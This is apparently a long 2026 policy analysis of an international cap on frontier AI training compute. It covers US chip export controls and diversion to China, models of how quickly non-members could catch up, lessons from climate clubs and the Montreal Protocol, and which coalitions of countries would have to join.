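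Sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China started slowly, partly because Beijing restricted imports. In July a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Beijing approved deliveries one by one and made each buyer keep most of its allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, outside the mainland.

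Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products to China in its third quarter and then stopped, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $31,000 per H100, the price implied by the MIRI agreement's figures, $2.4 billion would buy about 77,000 chips. H200s cost more, so the real number was probably lower, but three months of licensed sales may still have added more than half as much capacity as Huawei's data centre at Horinger has.

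The US government also had a financial interest in these sales, since it collected 25% of their value. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the head of BIS pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. If a quota regime left licensing to each supplier country, the controls would be only as strict as those of the most lenient supplier, and every supplier would lose money by refusing a sale.

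### Rented access, and the rules in December 2026

For years, American export controls did not apply to renting chips remotely. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could therefore remotely use one in Malaysia.

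A new rule narrowed this gap on 19 November 2026. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. The rule also covers linked data centres that work as one, and chips whose owner begins serving such customers later.

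BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. At 40% efficiency, that many chips could perform 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in nine months. The rule therefore allows a training run seven times the MIRI agreement's limit, but not one close to 10²⁶ FLOP.

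The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sold there will end up elsewhere.

| Transaction | US rule in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Selling H200-class chips to China | BIS reviews each application, but Nvidia has stopped shipping |
| Selling newer chips to China | BIS presumes refusal |
| Supplying a foreign data centre that rents more than about 760 H100s to Chinese companies | Licence needed |
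| Selling chips to a Malaysian or Brazilian company | Licence needed |
| Selling chips to an American company's data centre in Malaysia or Brazil | No licence needed if the company qualifies, but the seller must report it |
| Renting chips abroad to a French or Emirati developer | No limit on the amount |

The last two rows show what a quota regime would have to change. An American licensee can still build a cluster in Malaysia, which would be an obvious way around a territorial quota. The rental rule depends on where the customer is headquartered, so a developer from a friendly non-member country could rent as much compute as it wanted. To prevent leakage, the rental rule would have to cover every large training run, whoever the customer was.

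It is too early to know how well the new rule works. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until mid-February to obtain a licence, and BIS is taking comments on the rule until 19 January. Morrison Foerster expects disputes over the rule's claims about which earlier arrangements were legal. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the rule could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If that forecast is even roughly right, Chinese companies had been renting a huge amount of computing power abroad.

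Congress may soon tighten the controls again. In July, lawmakers moved to add three export-control measures to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). One of them, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, to China for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The other two would have the Commerce Department track AI chips and press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American limits on chipmaking equipment. The chair of the Senate Banking Committee backed them on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but none of them is law yet.

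Within two years, the United States has announced a worldwide licensing system, abandoned it, opened chip sales to China, restricted rentals and come close to banning sales of newer chips. A quota regime would need controls that survive a change of president, because a non-member could use even a single year of loose controls to buy enough chips for several large training runs.

### How many chips have reached China

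Belfield wrote in 2024 that most assessments found the diversion of chips to China "relatively small and insignificant". More recent reports suggest larger numbers, although nobody has published a reliable total.

The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that provides computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American authorities suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China, and the Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). The Information links Megaspeed's former head to more than $7 billion of Nvidia chip sales to China, enough to buy about 220,000 H100s, or twice the capacity of Horinger. That figure may include chips that stayed abroad and were legally rented by Chinese companies.

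Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell systems, which the United States bars Nvidia from selling to China. An export lawyer quoted in the article thinks this training may have taken place in data centres outside China. If so, the cause was a gap in the rules rather than a failure to enforce them, and the November rule is meant to close that gap.

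Diversion can matter to a quota even if it is small compared with Nvidia's sales. A developer needs only about 50,000 H100s, costing about $1.6 billion, to match the imagined regime's largest run within nine months. If all $7 billion had been spent on chips inside China, it would have bought enough for four such clusters. But the chips would have to be in one place, and those that arrive in small batches and go to many buyers are much less useful for a very large run.

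### China's own chips

A developer that can buy chips at home does not need to import them. Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips, but it makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. Its Horinger site has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's November 2026 analysis of the site found that electricity is not the main obstacle, because China has plenty.

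Chinese developers are nevertheless using these chips. In December 2026 TechNode reported, in *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*, that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. Inference like this is easier to move to a new type of chip than a large training run. But using Ascend chips for inference can free Nvidia chips for training, so domestic chips can increase frontier training even if developers never train on them.

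Belfield thought in 2024 that China was "years if not decades" from supplying itself with chips. This may still be true for the total number of chips, but it looks too optimistic for a single large run, since Horinger could in theory match the imagined regime's largest run in less than five months. Export controls imposed now could not prevent that, because the chips are already there, but they could still limit how many more such sites China builds.

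### How long a lead in compute lasts

Suppose that members cap their total training compute at a fixed level and that an outsider starts with a fraction k of it. The outsider's compute grows by a factor g each year. Better algorithms mean that a given amount of compute achieves a times as much each year, for members and outsider alike. The outsider then reaches the level that members had when the cap began after this many years:

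T₁ = ln(1/k) / ln(g × a)

It takes longer to pass the members, because their algorithms have improved too. The factor a cancels out, and only the growth in compute closes the gap:

T₂ = ln(1/k) / ln g

If the outsider starts with a tenth of the members' compute and doubles it every year, while algorithms improve threefold a year, the outsider reaches the members' original level in 1.3 years and passes them in 3.3 years.

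The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. The data end in 2023, and the estimated range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement a year. Later work from Epoch AI has found somewhat higher rates, and AI systems now do a growing share of the research. Threefold is therefore probably too low for 2026, so the table also includes a sixfold rate as an illustration.

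| Yearly growth in the outsider's compute | Years to reach members' original level (algorithms improve 3× a year) | The same, if algorithms improve 6× a year | Years to pass members |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1 | 1.3 | Never |
| 1.5× | 1.5 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| 2× | 1.3 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| 2.5× | 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.5 |
| 5× | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.4 |

Export controls make a large difference to the last column and a small one to the others. Chip sales worldwide have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If controls limited the outsider's growth to 1.5-fold a year, it would pass the members more than three years later than if it kept pace with those sales, but it would reach their original level only about five months later. So controls would do much more for members who want to stay ahead than for those who believe that models slightly better than today's are already too dangerous for anyone to build. A halt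 on imports would delay such models by about two years at most, and by less if algorithms improve faster.

These results assume that both sides devote the same share of their compute to their largest run. If members also limit single runs, an outsider with a tenth of their compute could put it all into one run and immediately have the largest model. The results also assume that the outsider has the members' methods as soon as they do. If its algorithms were always seven months behind, it would need 4.2 years to pass the members instead of 3.3. But a quota that covered experiments could slow the members' research. If their algorithms improved twofold a year while the outsider's improved threefold, the outsider would pass them in 2.1 years.

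Starting with a small fraction of the members' compute would hold an outsider back for only a few years if its own compute grew quickly. China has about a seventh as much AI compute as the United States. An outsider that started at that ratio to the members and doubled its compute yearly would pass them in 2.8 years.

### Whether controls speed up what they are meant to slow

Critics of export controls argue that they push China to build its own chip industry and find ways to train with less compute. Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in April that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". Belfield accepts that controls create these incentives, but replies that the incentives already exist under American policy and that advanced chips are extremely hard to make.

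Beijing held back most deliveries of the American H200 chip, which counts against the critics' claim that access to American chips would remove China's reason to build its own. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips. China had also made self-sufficiency in chips a national goal by 2015, seven years before the American controls. However, the controls may have made Beijing more determined, and the effect of that would not disappear when sales resumed.

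The catch-up formula shows roughly how much controls would have to strengthen an outsider's domestic chip industry to cancel their own benefit. Suppose that without controls the outsider would start with 20% of the members' compute and double it yearly, passing them after 2.3 years. With controls, it starts with 10%. If its compute still doubles each year, controls delay it by a full year. If a stronger domestic industry raises its growth to 2.2-fold a year, the delay shrinks to seven months. At 2.7-fold there is no delay, and above that the outsider passes the members sooner than it would have without controls. A factory that takes years to build could hardly raise growth that much in the first two years, so controls probably do delay the outsider at the start.

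The effect of more efficient methods is harder to judge. When a Chinese developer publishes one, members can use it too, so the outsider reaches their original level sooner but passes them on the same date. A method that the outsider keeps secret is more harmful. If the outsider's algorithms improved fourfold a year and the members' threefold, it would pass them in 2.3 years instead of 3.3, cancelling the controls' entire gain in the example.

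Controls that delay outside training may also weaken members' leverage later by encouraging outsiders to make their own chips. Members can refuse further shipments to an outsider that trains something alarming, but they permanently lose that option once it has its own factories. If controls delayed China by a year or two but left it fully self-sufficient, they would be worthwhile only if members used the delay to make advanced AI safer or to agree limits with China. Most other non-members have no chip industry to fall back on, so the same controls could hold them back for much longer.

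## Which countries have to join

Conditions on new chip sales might prevent most leakage if the non-members were all small countries with few chips, but no mix of charges, bans and controls would prevent much if the United States stayed out. The founders of a quota regime would therefore have to work out which countries need to join before deciding how strict the other measures should be.

### Why a country might stay out

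A country that stays out gets most of the safety that members' limits provide without limiting its own training. Economists call this free-riding. Suppose the government of the fifth country in the imagined regime values training without a cap at $20 billion a year. Joining would make the world a little safer, but most of that benefit would go to other countries, and its own share would be worth only $2 billion. Members can make staying out less attractive by refusing to sell the country chips, closing their markets to its AI and keeping it out of shared data centres.

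| Invented figures, $ billion a year | No penalties | Members have half the market, and another country sells chips | Members have nearly all markets and chip suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from uncapped training | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Its own share of the lost safety | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Loss of chips | 0 | 0 | −12 |
| Loss of markets | 0 | −3 | −6 |
| Loss of shared benefits | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Net gain from staying out | 18 | 13 | −4 |

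A country outside the regime loses markets roughly in proportion to the regime's share of the world economy, but it can still get the chips it needs from a single willing supplier that has enough. A regime that recruited every chip supplier but one might therefore get very little from its chip controls.

The $20 billion gain from racing ahead also grows as more competitors accept a cap. If uncapped training were worth $30 billion to the last country outside, that country would be $6 billion better off staying out than joining, even under the full set of penalties.

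The example also assumes that the government considers the danger moderate. The MIRI Technical Governance Team believes that a single superintelligence built with present methods could kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it. A government that agreed would not want to train one, even without a penalty. If the danger is that large, disagreement about it would be a bigger obstacle to membership than free-riding.

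### Nordhaus's climate club

The best-known answer to free-riding comes from the economist William Nordhaus, whose *Climate Clubs* (2015) first shows why voluntary climate agreements stay weak. A country that considers only its own interests sets a carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide multiplied by its share of the world economy. With ten equal countries, each sets a tenth of the right price. Two of them can do better by agreeing to count the damage to both, which doubles their price. But each further member raises the group's price again, which makes leaving more tempting. In this simple model, the only stable groups have two or three countries.

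In a climate club, members agree on a minimum carbon price and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of carbon content, to make those countries join. CBAM, by contrast, charges for the carbon in each product and aims to reduce leakage.

Nordhaus gives an example in which the other high-income countries have joined a club with a carbon price of $25 a tonne, and the United States is deciding whether to join. Without a tariff, the United States gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining, mostly because it can then levy the tariff on the countries still outside.

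He then simulated 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff for 15 world regions. Without a tariff, no region joined a club. At $25 a tonne, a tariff of 2% or 3% was enough to bring in all or nearly all regions, and at $50 a tariff of 5% achieved most of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring everyone in, because the cost of joining rises steeply with the carbon price while the penalty for staying out does not change.

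This would be a serious problem for a compute quota, because a fixed cap becomes stricter every year. In the imagined regime, the cap removes 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP of training in the first year and 44 × 10²⁷ in the second. A country that was glad to join at the start could want to leave two years later, unless members raised the cap or the penalties. Bourany (2024) describes the same trade-off for carbon, where a small group of countries can agree on a high tax but a larger group has to accept a lower tax.

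### How much the founders matter

Farrokhi and Lashkaripour (2025), in *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?*, compare a club with carbon border taxes in a more detailed model of world trade. Border taxes alone achieve only 3.4% of the extra emissions reduction that full cooperation would bring. They miss goods that countries do not trade, lower the price of fuel elsewhere, and in the model depend on an industry's average emissions, so a single firm gains nothing by cutting its own. (CBAM partly avoids this last weakness by accepting verified data from individual plants.)

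A club does much better, but how much better depends on who starts it. For each group of founders, Farrokhi and Lashkaripour looked for the highest carbon price at which every other country would still choose to join:

| Founders | Highest price with all countries in | Fall in world emissions |
|---|---|---|
| EU | $36 | 13.4% |
| EU and United States | $53 | 18.6% |
| EU, United States and China | $89 | 28.0% |

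With a worldwide carbon price at the ideal level, emissions would fall by 41%. When the EU and the United States found the club, countries that trade a lot with them, such as Canada, Brazil and South Korea, join first. The larger club can then threaten more trade, so others follow. China joins only in the fifth round and India in the sixth.

A quota regime could copy the uniform tariff as well as the idea of a club. Members would not need to know how much compute went into any model, which is the hardest part of a border charge. The tariff would also hurt a country whose government trained models only for its own use. Members would gain from imposing the tariff, at least while it stayed small, whereas suppliers lose sales under a chip ban.

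But in both models, governments pursue economic welfare. A tariff that persuades Brazil to accept a carbon price may have no effect on a government that expects a decisive military advantage from its next AI model. Nordhaus also assumes that countries first amend trade law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation, and he warns that linking a treaty to trade endangers an open trading system that took decades to build. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour let non-members retaliate, but only with trade taxes. China has stronger options. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which makers of electronics and chipmaking equipment need.

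### The Montreal Protocol

Countries have used trade penalties of this kind in a treaty that worked. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. UNEP's *Article 4* sets out what members must do about trade with non-members:

- ban imports of the original list of chemicals from 1990, and exports from 1993
- ban imports of listed products that contain them, such as refrigerators
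- decide by 1994 whether they could also ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them
- discourage exports of the technology for making and using the chemicals, and give no new subsidies or credit for exports of equipment that would help produce them

A country that has not joined can be exempted from the trade bans if it has submitted data showing that it fully complies with the limits and a meeting of the members agrees. The founders of a compute quota could adopt this clause almost as written, since it would answer the objection on which the United States lost its first shrimp case.

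The third rule is closest to the AI problem. A finished model is made with compute but does not contain it, and neither does a machine that engineers designed with the model's help. In 1993 the Protocol's members decided that a ban on products made with CFCs was not feasible. Microchips were one such product, because factories cleaned them with CFCs, which left no trace.

Every UN member has now joined the Montreal Protocol, so there are no countries left for its trade bans to apply to. We would expect this if the threat of bans had worked, but other features of the ozone problem also made agreement easier, and only some of them apply to compute.

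A few chemical companies, the largest of them DuPont, made most of the world's CFCs. The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated, and this concentration is the strongest similarity between the two cases.

Chemical companies could replace CFCs with coolants that did much less harm to the ozone layer, so people could keep using refrigerators and DuPont kept its customers. Better algorithms are the nearest substitute for compute, but if a model's danger comes from what it can do, a method that gives the same capability with less compute brings the danger back.

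**Gains to each member.** American officials calculated in the 1980s that the United States would benefit from cutting its CFCs even if no other country did, because preventing skin cancers was worth far more than the cuts would cost. Poorer countries had less to gain from the Montreal Protocol, and many of them joined after 1990, when richer members set up a fund to pay their costs. A government that capped AI training alone would not expect a similar benefit unless it thought its own developers were the main threat to it.

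Members of the Montreal Protocol can also check on each other from a distance. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Air sampling cannot detect a training run, but satellites can spot a large data centre and its power supply.

### What non-members could do, and what members could offer them

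The MIRI Technical Governance Team lists ways in which non-members could damage an agreement besides building a superintelligence. Members would have to monitor them, which costs money. This burden would be heaviest at the start, when many countries are outside and few are sharing the work, and it would deter small countries in particular from joining. A member could also cheat by moving secret research to a non-member. Finally, research on chips and algorithms in non-member countries would gradually reduce the cluster size needed to train a dangerous model, although the group expects that a country with little compute would need many years to cancel the members' advantage this way. That looks optimistic if the aim is to prevent models slightly better than today's, because algorithms are improving threefold a year.

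The group's main remedy is to get non-members to join. It would offer them time on the members' computing clusters for useful applications, and offer poorer countries technical help and money. The United States and China would pay for most of the early monitoring, so countries that joined later would pay less.

Besides controlling chip exports, members would ban imports of AI services from countries that stayed out, and could add sanctions and visa bans if those measures failed. Against anyone who seemed close to superintelligence, they would escalate from sanctions to cyberattacks, and finally to seizing or disabling the hardware. A country that withdrew would have to spend its last 12 months of membership helping to neutralise its clusters, and members could still act against it afterwards, so it could not escape the controls by joining, collecting chips and leaving.

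The group's own precedents suggest how uncertain this is. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite crippling sanctions. Iran stayed in the treaty, and other countries have repeatedly sabotaged its nuclear programme. Sabotage also makes sense only to prevent a catastrophe. Members of a quota meant to slow AI by a year or two could hardly justify disabling another country's data centre for training a model 20% over their limit. They would have to rely much more on the inducements.

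Countries that want AI for hospitals and schools might join in exchange for access to shared compute. The offer would appeal less to a government that wanted its own frontier developer, because that developer would depend on machines that other countries could switch off.

### Three possible coalitions

| Coalition | Supply it controls | Markets it controls | Main leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and its allies, including Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea | Nearly all advanced chips and the machines to make them | Most rich countries | China |
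| The same countries and China | Nearly all chips, including Chinese ones | Most of the world economy | Chips already in other countries |
| Middle powers, without the United States or China | Some vital steps in chipmaking, if the right countries join | The EU and other mid-sized economies | American and Chinese developers |

#### The United States and its allies

This coalition is the easiest to build from existing policy, because the United States already restricts chip sales to China and presses its allies to do the same. It would cover the top five frontier developers and at least 72% of the world's AI compute.

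This coalition would leave out China, which has about 10% of the world's compute, its own chip industry and a large home market. If China's compute doubled every year, it could pass the members in about three years, so the coalition could not hold a strict cap for long without losing the lead.

#### The United States, China and the chipmaking countries

Up to 18% of the world's AI compute would remain outside this coalition, which could be more than if only China and a few others stayed out. But that compute is spread over many countries, and none of them could replace its chips without the members' permission. The share of compute outside a coalition is therefore a poor measure of the threat to its quota. A country with 10% of the world's compute and its own chip factories is a bigger threat than 20 countries that share 18% and have no factories.

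Existing chips would still be a problem for the first few years. The first 200 megawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus could match the imagined regime's largest run in about two months. The founders would need the UAE to join, or would have to attach training limits to the chips before shipping them. They would have a lot of leverage, because most countries with many advanced chips depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both, according to the MIRI Technical Governance Team.

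If both the United States and China joined, the main danger would be cheating rather than leakage. Each would suspect the other of running a secret military programme, and inspectors' access to data centres in places like Inner Mongolia or Texas would matter much more than a small developer outside the regime. This coalition could contain leakage best, but it would also be the hardest to form.

#### A group of middle powers

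*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines an AI middle power as a place that hosts no frontier developer but has influence as a market or a rule-maker. According to the paper, no developer based in one has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Even Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada appear to fall below that threshold.

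If these countries adopted the imagined quota, which covers only runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would restrict none of their own developers. Training inside the regime would not fall, so there would be no leakage to measure, but the quota would also have no effect on the frontier. It could bind an American company that trained in one of their data centres, but the company could train in Texas instead.

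Middle powers mainly have influence over what American and Chinese companies may sell, but here too their rules are still limited. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the relevant provisions in the 20 jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and that none of the jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires developers to have their models evaluated. They also discuss the critic Anton Leicht, who argues that middle powers can't restrain frontier developers through domestic rules and should concentrate on how people use AI.

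A group that included Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could in theory do much more, because American developers need chips and machines from those countries. But the Dutch company ASML depends on American components, Taiwan depends on American military support, and the United States could retaliate severely. Middle powers could more plausibly train inspectors and agree on how to count FLOP, so that a quota would be ready if the two large powers ever wanted one.

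### Whether border measures spread policy

A coalition might also grow without threatening any country's whole economy if its border rules gave other governments a reason to copy its policy. CBAM does this by deducting carbon prices already paid abroad. If China charged its steelmakers the roughly €58 that CBAM adds to a tonne of their coil, the importer would owe nothing and China would keep the money.

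Several governments have adopted or expanded carbon pricing since the EU proposed CBAM. Turkey, which sends about 40% of its exports to the EU, passed a climate law in 2025 that creates a carbon market, and its officials have openly linked it to CBAM. China extended its national carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium that year. But China had planned to add these industries long before, and Turkey has climate targets of its own. CBAM probably affected the timing and the choice of industries in both countries, though nobody can say how much carbon pricing it caused.

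A compute charge with the same deduction would give the fifth country's government a reason to charge its own developers. That would spread a price on compute, which suits a regime that aims at fair competition. A safety regime would need other governments to adopt a limit, which would raise no revenue. A government would adopt one only if it valued access to members' markets and chips enough to give up the largest training runs.

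### The objection that the rules are imposed

India and other developing countries have condemned CBAM as a unilateral measure. They argue that rich countries caused most of the warming so far and now tax the exports of countries that are still industrialising. Economic models partly support this complaint. In Nordhaus's simulations, South Africa is one of the few regions that often lose from a climate club, because its economy depends on coal. *A Framework for Integrating Climate Goals into Trade Agreements* (Farrokhi, Lashkaripour and Taheri, 2025) finds that a carbon tax in one country shifts part of its burden to consumers in others.

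The objection would apply at least as strongly to a compute quota. A cap on training would arrive just after American companies had trained the largest models, and if members divided the quota according to past use, it would lock in those companies' lead. Developing countries would probably also have little say in the rules. Schwab and colleagues note that none of the 11 non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 AI treaty was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia.

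For now, a quota on frontier training would barely restrict most of these countries, because hardly any developer outside the United States and China could afford a run above 10²⁶ FLOP. But chip controls would also affect smaller models and inference, and poorer countries have good reason to doubt that a temporary limit would be lifted.

Members could also let each country choose how to meet the compute limit. *A WTO-Compatible Climate Club that Solves our Climate Problem* (2026) proposes a club that accepts any form of regulation that achieves the environmental goal, as the shrimp ruling requires. Similarly, a country could use licences, taxes or a public monopoly on large clusters, as long as no training run exceeded the limit. However, it would still have had no part in choosing that limit.

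Exempting poor countries, as Nordhaus suggests for carbon, would be risky. A poor country's factories add little to world emissions, but one exempt country with a large data centre could host the world's biggest training run. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out CFCs, but frontier training compute is growing fivefold a year, so even a two-year delay would be too long. Members could limit the risk by exempting only local developers and capping the size of their clusters.

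Paying countries to join is more promising. In Lashkaripour's *Climate Clubs and Carbon Border Adjustments*, a climate club that combines market access with a fund paid for by border taxes could sustain a carbon price of about $119 and halve world emissions, because the fund compensates countries that would otherwise lose by joining. Nordhaus warns that such payments can break up a coalition. If three countries share a surplus of 300 equally, two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave 80 for the third, and any new division can be upset in the same way. A compute regime could reduce this risk by fixing the shares in the treaty, for example by giving every member computing time in proportion to its population.

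### Where participation stands

Governments have so far agreed on much less than a quota. In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models before release (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). They also asked UN members to consider a new international body that would verify compliance and convene governments when AI crossed agreed thresholds. The United States, China, the UK, France, Japan and India had not signed when the Dutch government published the statement.

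The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain as signatories. The declaration was open to new endorsements, and the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, the UK and Sierra Leone. The signatories promise to develop common evaluation methods, share reports of serious incidents and clarify who is responsible for harm. Developers promise to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training. The declaration sets no limit on compute use and no penalty for staying out.

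Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that neither the United States nor China signed, though the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, while Google, Meta and SpaceXAI did not. On either list, the signatories look most like the group of middle powers. They include the Netherlands and Japan, which matter for chipmaking, but not Taiwan, South Korea or the two countries with 82% of the world's AI compute.
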